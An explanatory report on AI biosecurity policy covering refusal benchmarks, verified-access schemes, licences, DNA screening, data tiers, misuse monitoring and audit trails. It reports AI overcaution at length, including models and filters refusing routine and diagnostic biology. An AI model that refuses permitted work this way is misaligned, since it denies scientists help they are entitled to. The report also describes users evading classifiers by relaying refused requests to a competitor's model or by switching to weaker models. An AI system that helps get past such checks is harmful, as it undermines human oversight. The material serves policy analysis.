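*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents handle 61 routine biology tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented ones that concealed a hazard. In one routine task, the user wants to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, much as antivenom researchers do. In one hazardous task, the user asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and only the attached sequence file reveals that it is a toxin.

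Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all refused the routine tasks more often. Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model analysed anything. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined only 4%. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters reacted to words such as "pathogen" and missed the biology in the files.

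This is good evidence that the filters were crude, but the test was designed to expose that. Its authors gave the routine tasks alarming vocabulary and kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous ones. They also say that the routine tasks aren't perfectly safe and that a developer might reasonably refuse some of them. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes one of these authors, Patrick Boyle, describing his daily experience of frontier AI in May 2026 as "one of frustration".

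*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein design. Each set of three requests described the same task but changed the target from a harmless human protein to a riskier one. The models' refusal rates ranged from less than 1% to about 95%. A single refusal can stop an agent partway through a long task, so a biologist's choice of model could decide whether a project gets finished.

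The models that refused most often weren't always the best at recognising danger. Grok 4.20 was the best at telling harmless targets from dual-use ones, but it ranked seventh for refusals overall. The results also depend heavily on the test. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate in Weidener and colleagues' study, but it refused fewer than 30% of the hazardous questions in Marshall and colleagues' benchmark. It would be unwise to choose a model or a policy based on either test alone.

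Constantinides and Quick's *Asking open models about molecular biology* describes a September 2026 comparison that is smaller but easier to picture. It concerns clinical metagenomics, in which a laboratory sequences all the genetic material in a patient's sample to find out what is infecting them. Human DNA can swamp the microbe's, so laboratories sometimes add saponin, a soap-like substance that breaks open human cells, and an enzyme that destroys the DNA they release. Quick, a molecular biologist, asked each model to research how saponin acts on cell membranes and why the method works best in very salty conditions, then graded the reports.

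| Model | Effort setting | Grade | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Maximum | 85% | $0.99 | 27 min 0 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | Maximum | 85% | $0.05 | 3 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | High | 75% | $2.15 | 7 min 22 s |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | High | 75% | $0.61 | 19 min 9 s |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | Maximum | 75% | $0.36 | 4 min 34 s |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | High | 70% | $0.30 | 9 min 10 s |
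| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (open-weight) | High | 70% | $0.07 | 14 min 7 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | High | 60% | $0.04 | 4 min 1 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | Refused | $0.02 | Not given |

Claude Opus 5.5 refused, on biosecurity grounds, to answer a question about a technique for diagnosing infections, so in this case the safeguard hindered defence.

One prompt proves little beyond that. Quick wrote the question and was the only judge, and the post doesn't mention blind grading. Each model had one graded attempt at each setting. DeepSeek's grade rose from 60% to 85% with a higher effort setting, a bigger difference than any between Opus 5 and an open-weight model. Constantinides and Quick conclude that the open models gave answers as good as Opus's in less time and for a few pennies, but Kimi took far longer than Opus 5 and cost up to 99 cents. They acknowledge that the test is a "single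 example". They also describe Claude's filters as erratic, so Opus 5.5 might have answered on another day.

A larger test suggests the refusal wasn't an isolated case. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that on 29 October, Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the benchmark's 144 harmless or nearly harmless questions. A week later it answered 56.7%, while still refusing almost all the hazardous ones. Anthropic had evidently loosened its filters without giving up much protection, but even then the model refused more than four in ten of the questions that SecureBio thinks everyone should be able to ask.

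Other companies' models refuse fewer harmless questions. Grok 4.7 answered at least 97% of the same harmless questions, although the share of hazardous ones it refused fell from 88.5% to about 80% during October. LatchBio found no mistaken refusals by the earlier Grok 4.6 on its other biology benchmarks, whereas some models refused to help design cancer vaccines. Particular companies' filters therefore seem to cause much of the harm to research, and better filters could reduce it without open weights.

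These benchmarks measure refusals of questions chosen for the test. There doesn't seem to be a good survey of how often working biologists get refused, how much time they lose, or how many switch to another model. Refusals are mainly an annoyance if most biologists reword the question and carry on, but they are much more serious if students abandon projects.

Refusals also support the case for verified access. Wintermute and colleagues say that a consumer assistant open to everyone shouldn't have to meet the same standard as a controlled platform for verified life scientists. A biologist frustrated by refusals could reasonably want either open weights or an easier way to prove who they are. Their preference will probably depend on whether they expect to be approved.

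### Who gets left out

Approval is hardest for people without a well-known institution behind them. An independent researcher may have no organisation to sign an application. A student depends on a supervisor and may want to explore a subject outside the approved project. A small college may have competent biologists but no security office. Scientists in countries where a provider doesn't offer its service can't apply at all.

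Online DNA ordering has given small teams abilities that used to be confined to major institutions, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter from researchers and technology developers. Language models could do something similar for expertise, and restricting access could deny small teams that benefit. A virologist at a large university can already ask a specialist down the corridor many questions, so a model may matter more to someone who has no such colleague.

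Under the sponsorship system that Feldman and colleagues propose, an institution would risk its own access for someone it can't supervise and get little in return. Universities would probably sponsor former colleagues and existing collaborators, which wouldn't help a researcher without contacts. A professional society or public body might be more willing, especially if a sponsored user's misconduct didn't count against its other members. But that protection would also give it less reason to check the people it sponsors carefully.

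Free seats remove the price but don't change who is eligible. OpenAI's academic seats, for instance, are for laboratories at American universities, so a student in Uganda or an independent researcher in Ohio can't use one. Price may not be the main obstacle, since every answer in the September comparison cost less than $2.20. Free seats would be more useful if a provider reserved some for applicants without a recognised institution and paid for the extra work of checking them.

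Publishing the criteria would take little effort and would probably help more people. Applicants would know what to prove, and a rejected laboratory could see which requirement it had failed. Clear criteria can still be unfair. For example, a rule requiring three published papers would be easy to understand but would exclude most students.

None of these remedies helps scientists in countries the provider doesn't serve. A foreign sponsor couldn't legitimately lend them a login, and export rules may forbid the company from making an exception. Open-weight models are their obvious alternative, so they have a stronger case for open access than a biologist whose only objection is that the forms are tedious.

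### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Some developers publish weights under a responsible-AI licence (RAIL), which forbids listed uses. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) proposed using such licences because they are easier to enforce than ethical guidelines. The model's owner can sue someone who breaks the licence, either for breach of contract or for infringing intellectual property rights.

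Nobody has to approve the user, so an independent researcher gets the same model as a large university. The French government's digital regulation centre says it prefers very open models with a licence that forbids unethical use.

McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, and found that almost 650,000 had a licence. About 12.1% of the licensed models, fewer than 80,000, had terms restricting users' behaviour, while 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences.

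They also studied 308 licences created with their online generator. Users most often chose clauses against deception, breaking the law and malware. They least often chose clauses about activities that risk death or injury, perhaps because they found it hard to imagine a text generator causing physical harm. So even developers who wanted restrictions were often thinking about fake news rather than pathogens.

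A model's owner can sue only after discovering a license violation. Software can search public code for a licensed model, but it can't determine what someone is using the model for. Researchers are developing "fingerprints" that identify a model inside another product and watermarks for its output. These might help an owner catch a company that sells a prohibited service, but they can't detect someone who asks the model questions on their own computer and never publishes the answers. McDuff and colleagues say that tools for tracking compliance are "severely lacking", and that small developers may have trouble finding out how people use their models.

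Developers also change their minds. DeepSeek released its V3 model with behavioural restrictions, then released R1 under the permissive MIT licence, which has none. According to McDuff and colleagues, part of the difficulty is that courts haven't tested such restrictions.

Many open-source supporters reject the restrictions on principle, because free software is supposed to let people run a program for any purpose. The more important, practical objection is that the licences offer very little protection against a determined attacker. Somebody preparing a biological attack is already risking prison and is unlikely to worry about a copyright claim. The licences may still influence companies and universities, which have lawyers and reputations.

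### Checking DNA orders instead

Another option is to leave models open and check a later step. Someone with instructions for making a virus still needs biological material, and one way to get it is to order custom DNA from a company that synthesizes it. The company can compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and find out who the customer is. Someone who only wants an explanation of a virus wouldn't need anyone's approval.

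AI companies support this too. SlashGear's *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make* reports that executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic joined the call in June 2026 for Congress to make screening compulsory, when it was still largely voluntary. Marrogi's article responded to that campaign, so moving the checks away from the model doesn't satisfy every critic.

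On 5 November the US government issued a national screening policy. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the change real progress.

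Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, but pointed out that suppliers need to screen only sequences of at least 50 base pairs (the units of DNA). He worried that an attacker could order shorter pieces from several suppliers and join them. He also objected that the policy covers only researchers with federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins added that it applies only in the United States and does nothing about machines laboratories already own, apart from encouraging manufacturers to buy them back. There are also ways to modify an organism without ordering its DNA from scratch.

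The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to implement much of this quickly, without enough dedicated funding. Esvelt also expects a lot of extra work for institutions' biosafety officers. Small institutions would presumably find that work hardest, as they do with checks on model users.

Congress could extend the DNA screening rules to private buyers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says the necessary legal text already exists. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, one of the proposals before Congress, would set requirements for companies that sell synthetic genetic material. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that American rules could also influence foreign suppliers that want to keep their American customers, and warns of regulatory capture.

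Supporters of screening don't expect it to catch everything. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 on behalf of the funder Sentinel Bio. By then, more than 80% of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to suppliers that screen, and both targets are only just met, an order sent to a randomly chosen supplier has a 72% chance of reaching one that screens well (0.8 × 0.9). An attacker who knew which suppliers to avoid could evade screening much more often. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and disclosures to leave it somewhat unclear which companies might let an order through, even though clearer information would help honest customers.

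They also want DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy. Screening still restricts who can buy it, and a community laboratory may have as much trouble proving its legitimacy to a DNA supplier as to OpenAI. But the laboratory would face the check when ordering DNA, and could ask a model as many questions as it liked beforehand.

Screening can't completely replace safeguards on models. An open-weight model that competently helped people evade screening would make it less effective. Screening also does little about chemical weapons, or about someone who steals a pathogen from a laboratory.

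### Restricting the most dangerous data

Governments and research funders could also act before anyone trains a model. A proposal published in *Science* in February 2026 would sort biological datasets into five "biosecurity data levels", from 0 to 4, modelled on the safety levels for laboratories. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* explains that the levels depend on how much a dataset could help an AI model gain worrying abilities, and that controls get stricter as the level rises. Most biological data would stay open. The controls would focus on new virology data, especially measurements that link changes in a pathogen's genes to how easily it spreads, how severe a disease it causes or how well it escapes immunity.

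There is reasonable evidence that leaving data on a subject out of training makes a model less capable in that subject. ESM3, a model of proteins, performed substantially worse on virus-related tasks when its developers left out viral proteins, and Evo 2 had similar gaps. A developer could publish the weights of such a model with less risk, and users wouldn't need a licence. This is probably the closest option to what supporters of open access want.

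Controls on new data can't remove what is already public, and researchers partly restored Evo 2's missing ability with further training. General-purpose language models also learn from the text of scientific papers, so restricting a dataset would achieve less if the paper about it described the most important results.

Somebody would still have to decide who may use the restricted data. The proposal cites existing systems for sensitive medical records, such as OpenSAFELY in Britain, where researchers can run analyses without taking the records away. A similar system might let small laboratories study dangerous viruses without holding the data themselves, provided they were allowed to apply.

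The hardest case for tiered access is an outbreak, when scientists need to share data on a new pathogen quickly and widely. A rule could lift the restrictions once health authorities declared an emergency, but laboratories may need the data most in the days before the declaration, while they are still finding out how dangerous the pathogen is.

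## Whether usage records can tell misuse from research

Most arguments for access schemes assume that a provider can use a hosted model's records to find people preparing to cause harm. The best public evidence comes from a threat report Anthropic published in September 2026. Its cases suggest that investigators can use these records to find worrying research, but often can't tell from them what the research is for.

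### From a request to a decision

The provider logs each request along with the answer, the account and the time. For an agent, the log also has to include the programs it ran and the files it opened.

A classifier then scores the exchange. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes monitors that run constantly on every product with a frontier model. If a response looks unsafe, the system blocks it and starts an automated review.

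The score for one request is weak evidence, so the provider next links the request to the account's earlier activity. A student might ask once how to grow a virus. A user who asks how to grow it, then how to alter it and then how to spread it is more worrying, even if each question seemed acceptable at the time. *BioShield* (2026), a proposed firewall for biology models, tracks cumulative risk across a user's messages for this reason. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a user planning a cyberattack may also spread the steps over several sessions, accounts, products and tools, so the provider has to link those records too.

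The provider can also compare the activity with the user's declared purpose. Customers in the verification programmes have declared one, but most people who use a general chatbot haven't.

If the case still looks suspicious, a person reviews it. Ideally, the reviewer would understand both biology and how people exploit models, but few people do. When OpenAI recruited specialists to attack its own safeguards, most of the experienced attackers couldn't necessarily judge whether a biological answer was harmful, and most biologists had little practice at exploiting models. For the most sophisticated tests, the company put attackers and biologists on the same teams.

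The reviewer can clear, restrict or report the account. OpenAI can suspend an account, investigate the user further and, in egregious cases, notify law enforcement. In September 2026, OpenAI added a milder option with GPT-6 Astra, which it trained with a second, stricter limit on dual-use biology that the company can switch on in high-risk situations. A wrongly suspected scientist might then keep the account but lose some answers, perhaps without knowing why.

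The provider should also save the reviewer's decision. Otherwise the influenza group from the earlier sections, once cleared, could go through the same review a week later for an almost identical question.

All of this takes time, and some answers will reach the user before anyone looks at the pattern. OpenAI accepts some of that risk in biology. It is less worried about one answer getting past one layer of defence because, like Greenblatt, it thinks an attacker would probably need repeated help. OpenAI presents this as a hypothesis, and it seems reasonable for a novice trying to make a known pathogen but less so for an expert stuck on a single step.

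### Five research projects that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases that concern biology. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of potential misuse of its platform to develop biological weapons. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries and many scientific details. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm.

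In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated because of this combination of subject and institution, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the application.

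The request would normally have gone through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to language models. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform used a service that retained no data, which hid the content of its customers' requests. But the platform's developers also used Claude through other accounts, where they discussed how sensitive their academic customers were to the classifier. They built a feature that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

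Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days. Claude later helped edit documents from the chikungunya research. These documents described the changes to the virus as losses of function instead of gains. Anthropic infers from them that the project had moved beyond a funding proposal.

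Also in May, Anthropic found that a researcher outside the US had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. Claude helped plan the study, analyse data and write up the work, though Anthropic judges that this help was mostly clerical. The plan was at an early stage, but it included engineering the virus to carry changes linked to airborne spread, and the researcher's files suggested that the group probably had the virus. Because Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest.

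Another user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application came from a state-associated laboratory and concerned orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The applicants proposed to identify viral genes that disable the host's defences and to confirm that removing one of them weakens the virus. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen those genes. The classifier didn't block the work, which was explicitly about weakening a virus. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

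The other two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One compiled an atlas of venom molecules and built software to optimise them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers, antidepressants and other drugs. Some of the molecules acted on targets involved in paralysis. The second researcher redesigned toxins by computer for a national research programme, mostly in a therapeutic context. This researcher told Claude to describe a bacterial toxin and a viral protein vaguely in quarterly progress reports.

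Anthropic's classifier let most of the venom and toxin work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic banned these researchers in May for using Claude from places it doesn't serve.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic doesn't say how many had that potential, how it linked activity to institutions, or how many accounts it examined. The figure of 35 counts research projects in a selected group of users, so it can't be converted into a rate of misuse.

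Some reactions went further than the evidence. In the New York Times story *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz wrote of "potential plots" by scientists, but also reported that Anthropic couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) were more cautious in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, describing the cases as work that could support weapons development.

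David Stiefel, a biosecurity expert, argues in NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that people should neither dismiss the findings nor overreact to them, but he also thinks they are clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. The hackers and fraudsters in the same report support that claim, but the biology cases don't establish it because nobody has shown that any of these scientists wanted to hurt anyone.

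In *Anthropic report*, the physician Céline Gounder (2026) says that Anthropic "voluntarily blocked" five concerning chats and that no legal guardrails exist to stop potentially nefarious use. "Blocked" is too generous, since the people behind three of the five projects got most or all of the help they asked for before Anthropic banned the accounts. But she is right to worry about relying on voluntary action, because a competitor could have seen the same activity and done nothing.

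### What made the projects look suspicious

The text of the requests was rarely enough to tell misuse from research. In the chikungunya case, the classifier found the application, but much of the concern came from the military institute's involvement, which Anthropic learned about from the application. An identity check might have revealed the institute sooner, but it would also have confirmed that the applicants were genuine virologists, so it would have helped only if Anthropic already had a view about which institutions to distrust.

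Several users hid their locations, but this is weak evidence of bad intentions. A scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide their location to use Claude, whatever they study. The 30-day search found mostly ordinary civilian science, even among users linked to institutions that Anthropic considers adversarial. The toxin researcher's vague progress reports look more suspicious, but scientists also keep unpublished work vague because they are afraid of rivals.

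The rule about countries also made enforcement easier, because Anthropic could ban the venom and toxin researchers without deciding what their research was for. If a scientist in Boston had done the same work under their own name, the company would have needed another reason to act, and none of the five cases shows how it would have decided.

Even a truthful declaration of purpose can mislead. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive science, because nobody had told them the programme's overall goal. If one of them had used a language model, the request, the declared purpose and the scientist's beliefs would all have matched. A reviewer would have needed intelligence about the institution to see anything wrong.

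The poxvirus application shows two practical limits of usage records. One account contained the work of more than a dozen unrelated people, so combining its records would have made their work look like one person's. The application also took only about an hour, while the bird flu researcher sent messages for weeks, which gave Anthropic much longer to notice a pattern.

Anthropic concludes that providers need information about a user's account and institution to tell whether the user is legitimate, and that they must retain at least some data. It thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. Anthropic runs such a programme, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the venom case is a good argument for it, because the same software could help design a painkiller or a paralysing agent.

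### The cases nobody found

Anthropic can't count the projects it missed. It calls the published cases the most notable and novel it has identified, which makes them a poor sample even of the cases it found. The chikungunya application is the only case for which it explains how the investigation began. It doesn't say how many biologists it investigated and then cleared, or whether it later judged any of the bans to be mistakes.

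None of the biology cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos. Their stricter safeguards may have kept such users away, or someone may have got past the safeguards unnoticed. The platform's customers could still reach Claude through services that retained no data, so some of the activity Anthropic most wanted to see was probably the hardest to find. Anthropic also couldn't see how the competitor's model responded to the requests the platform diverted to it.

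A provider could estimate its miss rate by hiring specialists to pose as attackers and counting how many its reviewers caught, much as Greenblatt suggested. The result would depend on whether the specialists behaved like real attackers, and someone playing a role for a week may be less patient than a state laboratory.

Shared tests of misuse monitors are becoming available, at least for agents. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) contains simulated records of agents carrying out harmful tasks, including tasks that a user has split into smaller parts. The harmful requests come from public datasets, an open-weight model wrote the rest of each record, and other language models marked where the harm began. Researchers can use these records to compare monitors without exposing private conversations. But a monitor that does well on them could still fail to detect misuse by a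 real virologist with a convincing project, because the tasks are fictional and the hardest part of the real cases was deciding whether they were harmful at all.

The benchmark's ethics statement describes monitors as a form of surveillance and treats their false positives as an ethical question. The number of innocent people a monitor flags depends heavily on how rare misuse is.

### Twenty dangerous accounts in a million

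Anthropic's biology cases don't show how many harmless users its monitoring flags, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, and 20 of them belong to people preparing serious harm. The provider has a very good detector, which catches 95% of the dangerous accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others.

Suppose 20 of one million accounts are dangerous, and a system that screens usage records flags 95% of the dangerous accounts and 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 19 dangerous accounts and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 264 would be correct.

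More generally, if *p* is the share of accounts that are dangerous, *c* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless accounts that it wrongly flags, then the proportion of flags that are correct is

*cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, false flags far outnumber true ones unless *f* is tiny too. Improving the catch rate hardly helps, because a detector that caught all 20 dangerous accounts would still flag about 250 harmless accounts for each dangerous one. For half of its flags to be correct, the original detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless account in 53,000.

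Now suppose that users have declared what they are working on, and that checking the flags against these declarations removes nine out of ten false ones. The influenza group is no longer flagged because its questions fit its vaccine project. If the check doesn't remove any dangerous accounts, about one in 27 of the remaining flags is correct.

| | Detector alone | With declared purposes |
|---|---|---|
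| Dangerous accounts flagged | 19 | 19 |
| Harmless accounts flagged | About 5,000 | About 500 |
| Correct flags | 1 in 264 | 1 in 27 |
| Dangerous accounts missed | 1 | 1 |
| Review time at one hour per flag | About 5,020 hours | About 520 hours |

A reviewer working 40 hours a week would need about 125 weeks to review the first set of flags and 13 weeks to review the second. With fewer cases, the reviewer could also spend longer on each one and perhaps ask the scientist or their institution for an explanation.

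But the reviewer can't simply approve the detector's decisions. Even after the comparison, 26 of every 27 flagged accounts are harmless, so an automatic ban would exclude about 500 innocent users to stop 19 dangerous ones. If reviewers correctly cleared 95% of the harmless accounts and recognised 80% of the dangerous ones, about 25 harmless accounts and 15 dangerous ones would remain under suspicion. This is much better than an automatic ban, but most of the remaining suspects would be innocent, and the reviewers would have cleared four dangerous users.

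The example also assumes that no attacker passes the comparison by inventing a purpose, which an attacker could do. If ten of the 19 succeeded, only nine true flags would remain among about 500 false ones, so one flag in 57 would be correct. The number of dangerous accounts is just as uncertain. If there were two in a million instead of 20, only about one in 264 of the flags left after the comparison would be correct, the same rate as the detector alone in the original example.

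The false flags also wouldn't be spread evenly across users, because people who ask about cooking or tax returns would hardly ever trigger a biology detector. If 20,000 of the million accounts belonged to people who worked with pathogens, and they received nearly all of the 5,000 false flags, nearly a quarter of them would be wrongly flagged. A virology department could therefore find a false-positive rate of 0.5% intolerable even if the provider considered it negligible.

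Published results for real filters can hide this problem because harmful requests make up a far larger share of test sets than of ordinary use. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, tested a filter at three levels of strictness. At the middle level, it caught 60% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless ones, and 90% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that about half of the test requests were harmful. If the filter performed equally well on the million accounts in the example, it would catch 12 dangerous accounts and wrongly flag about 67,000 others, so only about one flag in 5,600 would be correct.

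The catch rate alone is also a poor guide because it leaves out how often a model refuses harmless sequences. In *BioFirewall*'s tests on genetic and protein sequences, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxins and Claude Opus 4.8 with 76.4%, but Sonnet also refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences, against 6.6% for Opus. A refusal doesn't prove that a model recognised the hazard, since it may be avoiding anything that looks like biology.

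### Loosening the filter on Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately made a similar trade-off when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic said the alternative was to delay the model's general release by weeks or months while it improved the filter.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the broad filter had stopped some sessions in the middle of a task because of harmless requests. It also quotes one of the users who joked about the filter, saying that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

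A test from before the change suggests the complaints had merit. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave Fable questions from eight medical and biological benchmarks. It refused 17.4% of the questions in a set based on the US medical licensing exam. Of the 258 questions in that set that Fable refused or got wrong, the three other models in the study all answered 215 correctly, so most of the questions it missed were not the hard ones.

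On a test of rare-disease diagnosis, Fable refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. A typical case was a list of symptoms from a child with an inherited metabolic disorder, which has no obvious connection to weapons. When Okonkwo and colleagues removed the part of the prompt that cast Fable as a clinical assistant, Fable still refused 1,011 of those 1,115. The two older Claude models in the study and GPT-5 refused none.

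Okonkwo and colleagues couldn't tell whether Fable refused because Anthropic's biology filter was catching far more than intended or for some other reason. Anthropic had said that Fable would pass blocked questions to an older model, but this apparently never happened in the researchers' tests. They also sent each question only once, through the developer interface, so users of the Claude app may have had different results.

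On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new version of the filter. Over several weeks, the company had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and described harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable handed about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker Opus 5 across the company's products.

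Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) repeated the 85% figure on 1 September, when Fable 5.1 came out. The figure probably refers to the same change, since a second 85% cut would have removed nearly 98% of the original interventions.

For every 100 biology requests Fable used to pass on, it would now pass on about 15. This helps doctors and students, and it shows that much of the original blocking was unnecessary even by Anthropic's standards. But we can't tell from this drop how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes, or how many dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic checked that the new filter would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but did not publish a miss rate with the announcement.

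The filter does not need to be nearly as accurate as a system for banning people, because a user whose question is wrongly blocked usually gets a weaker answer, while a wrongly banned scientist may lose a tool they rely on every day. Anthropic deliberately has the filter block some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. A similar margin would be hard to defend if every flag led to a ban.

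Better rules also can't help everyone. Anthropic never meant to block questions about blood tests, but it does want to keep unverified users away from virology, so even a perfectly accurate filter could block most of an unverified virologist's work.

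## How an access scheme could be audited

Nearly all the figures on how well access schemes work come from the companies that run them. Anthropic measured the effect of loosening its own filter, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it vets biologists strictly enough. An auditor could check such judgements against the companies' records. Neither company seems to have published an outside audit of its biology programme, although much of what an auditor would need already exists.

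### Four questions for an auditor

An auditor could ask whether the company's approvals were justified, whether its records are complete and unaltered, whether its staff handled alerts properly, and whether the scheme reduced harm. A good result on one question is weak evidence about the others. For example, a company could approve access carelessly but still keep perfect records.

| Question | Evidence the auditor needs | What could mislead the auditor |
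|---|---|---|
| Were approvals justified? | Application files, written criteria and the reviewer's reasons | A convincing file from a dishonest applicant |
| Are the records complete and unaltered? | The log, a way to detect changes, and separate counts of usage | Events that nobody logged |
| Did staff handle alerts properly? | The conversation, the user's declared purpose, the decision and its timing | Conversations that the provider deleted or never held |
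| Did the scheme reduce harm? | An estimate of what would have happened without it | Years without an attack |

Approvals are hard to judge without a clear written standard. An auditor can easily check whether OpenAI ran its business verification on an applicant. But OpenAI also looks for a "credible use case", and two sensible reviewers could disagree about whether a small laboratory's plan is credible. The auditor therefore needs to see the reviewer's reasons as well as the decision.

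The most useful alerts to recheck are those that staff dismissed. A specialist could reread a sample of them without knowing what the original reviewer decided. If the specialist and the original reviewer often disagree, either the rules are vague or somebody is making mistakes.

Reduced harm is the hardest to show, because attacks are rare and nobody can observe what would have happened without the scheme. Suppose there would be one attack every 20 years on average without the scheme, and the scheme halves that rate. The chance of five years without an attack is then 88% with the scheme and 78% without it, so five such years would be only weak evidence that the scheme works. If the scheme had no effect, the chance of seeing no attacks would fall to 5% only after about 60 years.

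A fall in suspicious requests is ambiguous, since attackers may have given up or moved to another model. An auditor would therefore have to measure intermediate results, such as how many false applicants gain access and how many planted requests the reviewers catch.

### What an audit trail contains

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives a detailed design for the records, though it is intended for organisations that build or deploy language models, not for schemes that vet users. In one of its examples, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank struggles to work out which version of the chatbot was running and who had approved it, because the evidence is scattered across configuration files and email threads. An AI company could have the same trouble explaining, a year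 later, why it had approved a particular laboratory.

Their audit trail is a chronological log. Software automatically adds an entry when, for instance, a new version of a model goes live, a user sends a request or a filter blocks an answer. People add entries for decisions, which can be approvals, waivers (exceptions to the rules for a limited time or purpose) or attestations (statements that somebody has met a requirement). Each decision entry names the person responsible and gives their reasons, the scope of the decision and the supporting documents.

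For the influenza group from the earlier sections, an approval entry could list OpenAI's reviewer, the vaccine project, the access tier and the application file. Later entries would record each scientist the group added, each alert and the reviewer's response to it. If OpenAI gave a hospital access without the usual security checks during an outbreak, a waiver would record who allowed this and when the exception ended.

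Ojewale and colleagues also suggest rules about the order of log entries. For example, a high-risk model might need a logged approval before anyone could deploy it. An access scheme could apply the same rule to users, and a program could then check every account, instead of a sample, for use of a restricted model without an earlier approval.

The audit trail is append-only, so staff can add entries but can't change or delete old ones without leaving a trace. The auditor can use a separate interface to select the entries about one model or deployment, put them in order and export them. The trail can also record each export, so it shows who has looked at what. To protect private material, entries can contain a redacted summary and point to a fuller log that fewer people may open.

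Ojewale and colleagues have built a small open-source audit trail, which shows that the basic parts work together. They leave to future research how auditors would use such a trail and whether it changes anyone's behaviour. A busy service could generate millions of entries, so auditors would need software to pick out the unusual ones.

### How a chain of hashes exposes changes

The trail uses a hash function to detect tampering. The function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same string, but even a tiny change to the data gives a completely different one. Finding other data that gives the same string should be practically impossible.

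Each entry in the log includes a hash that depends on the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

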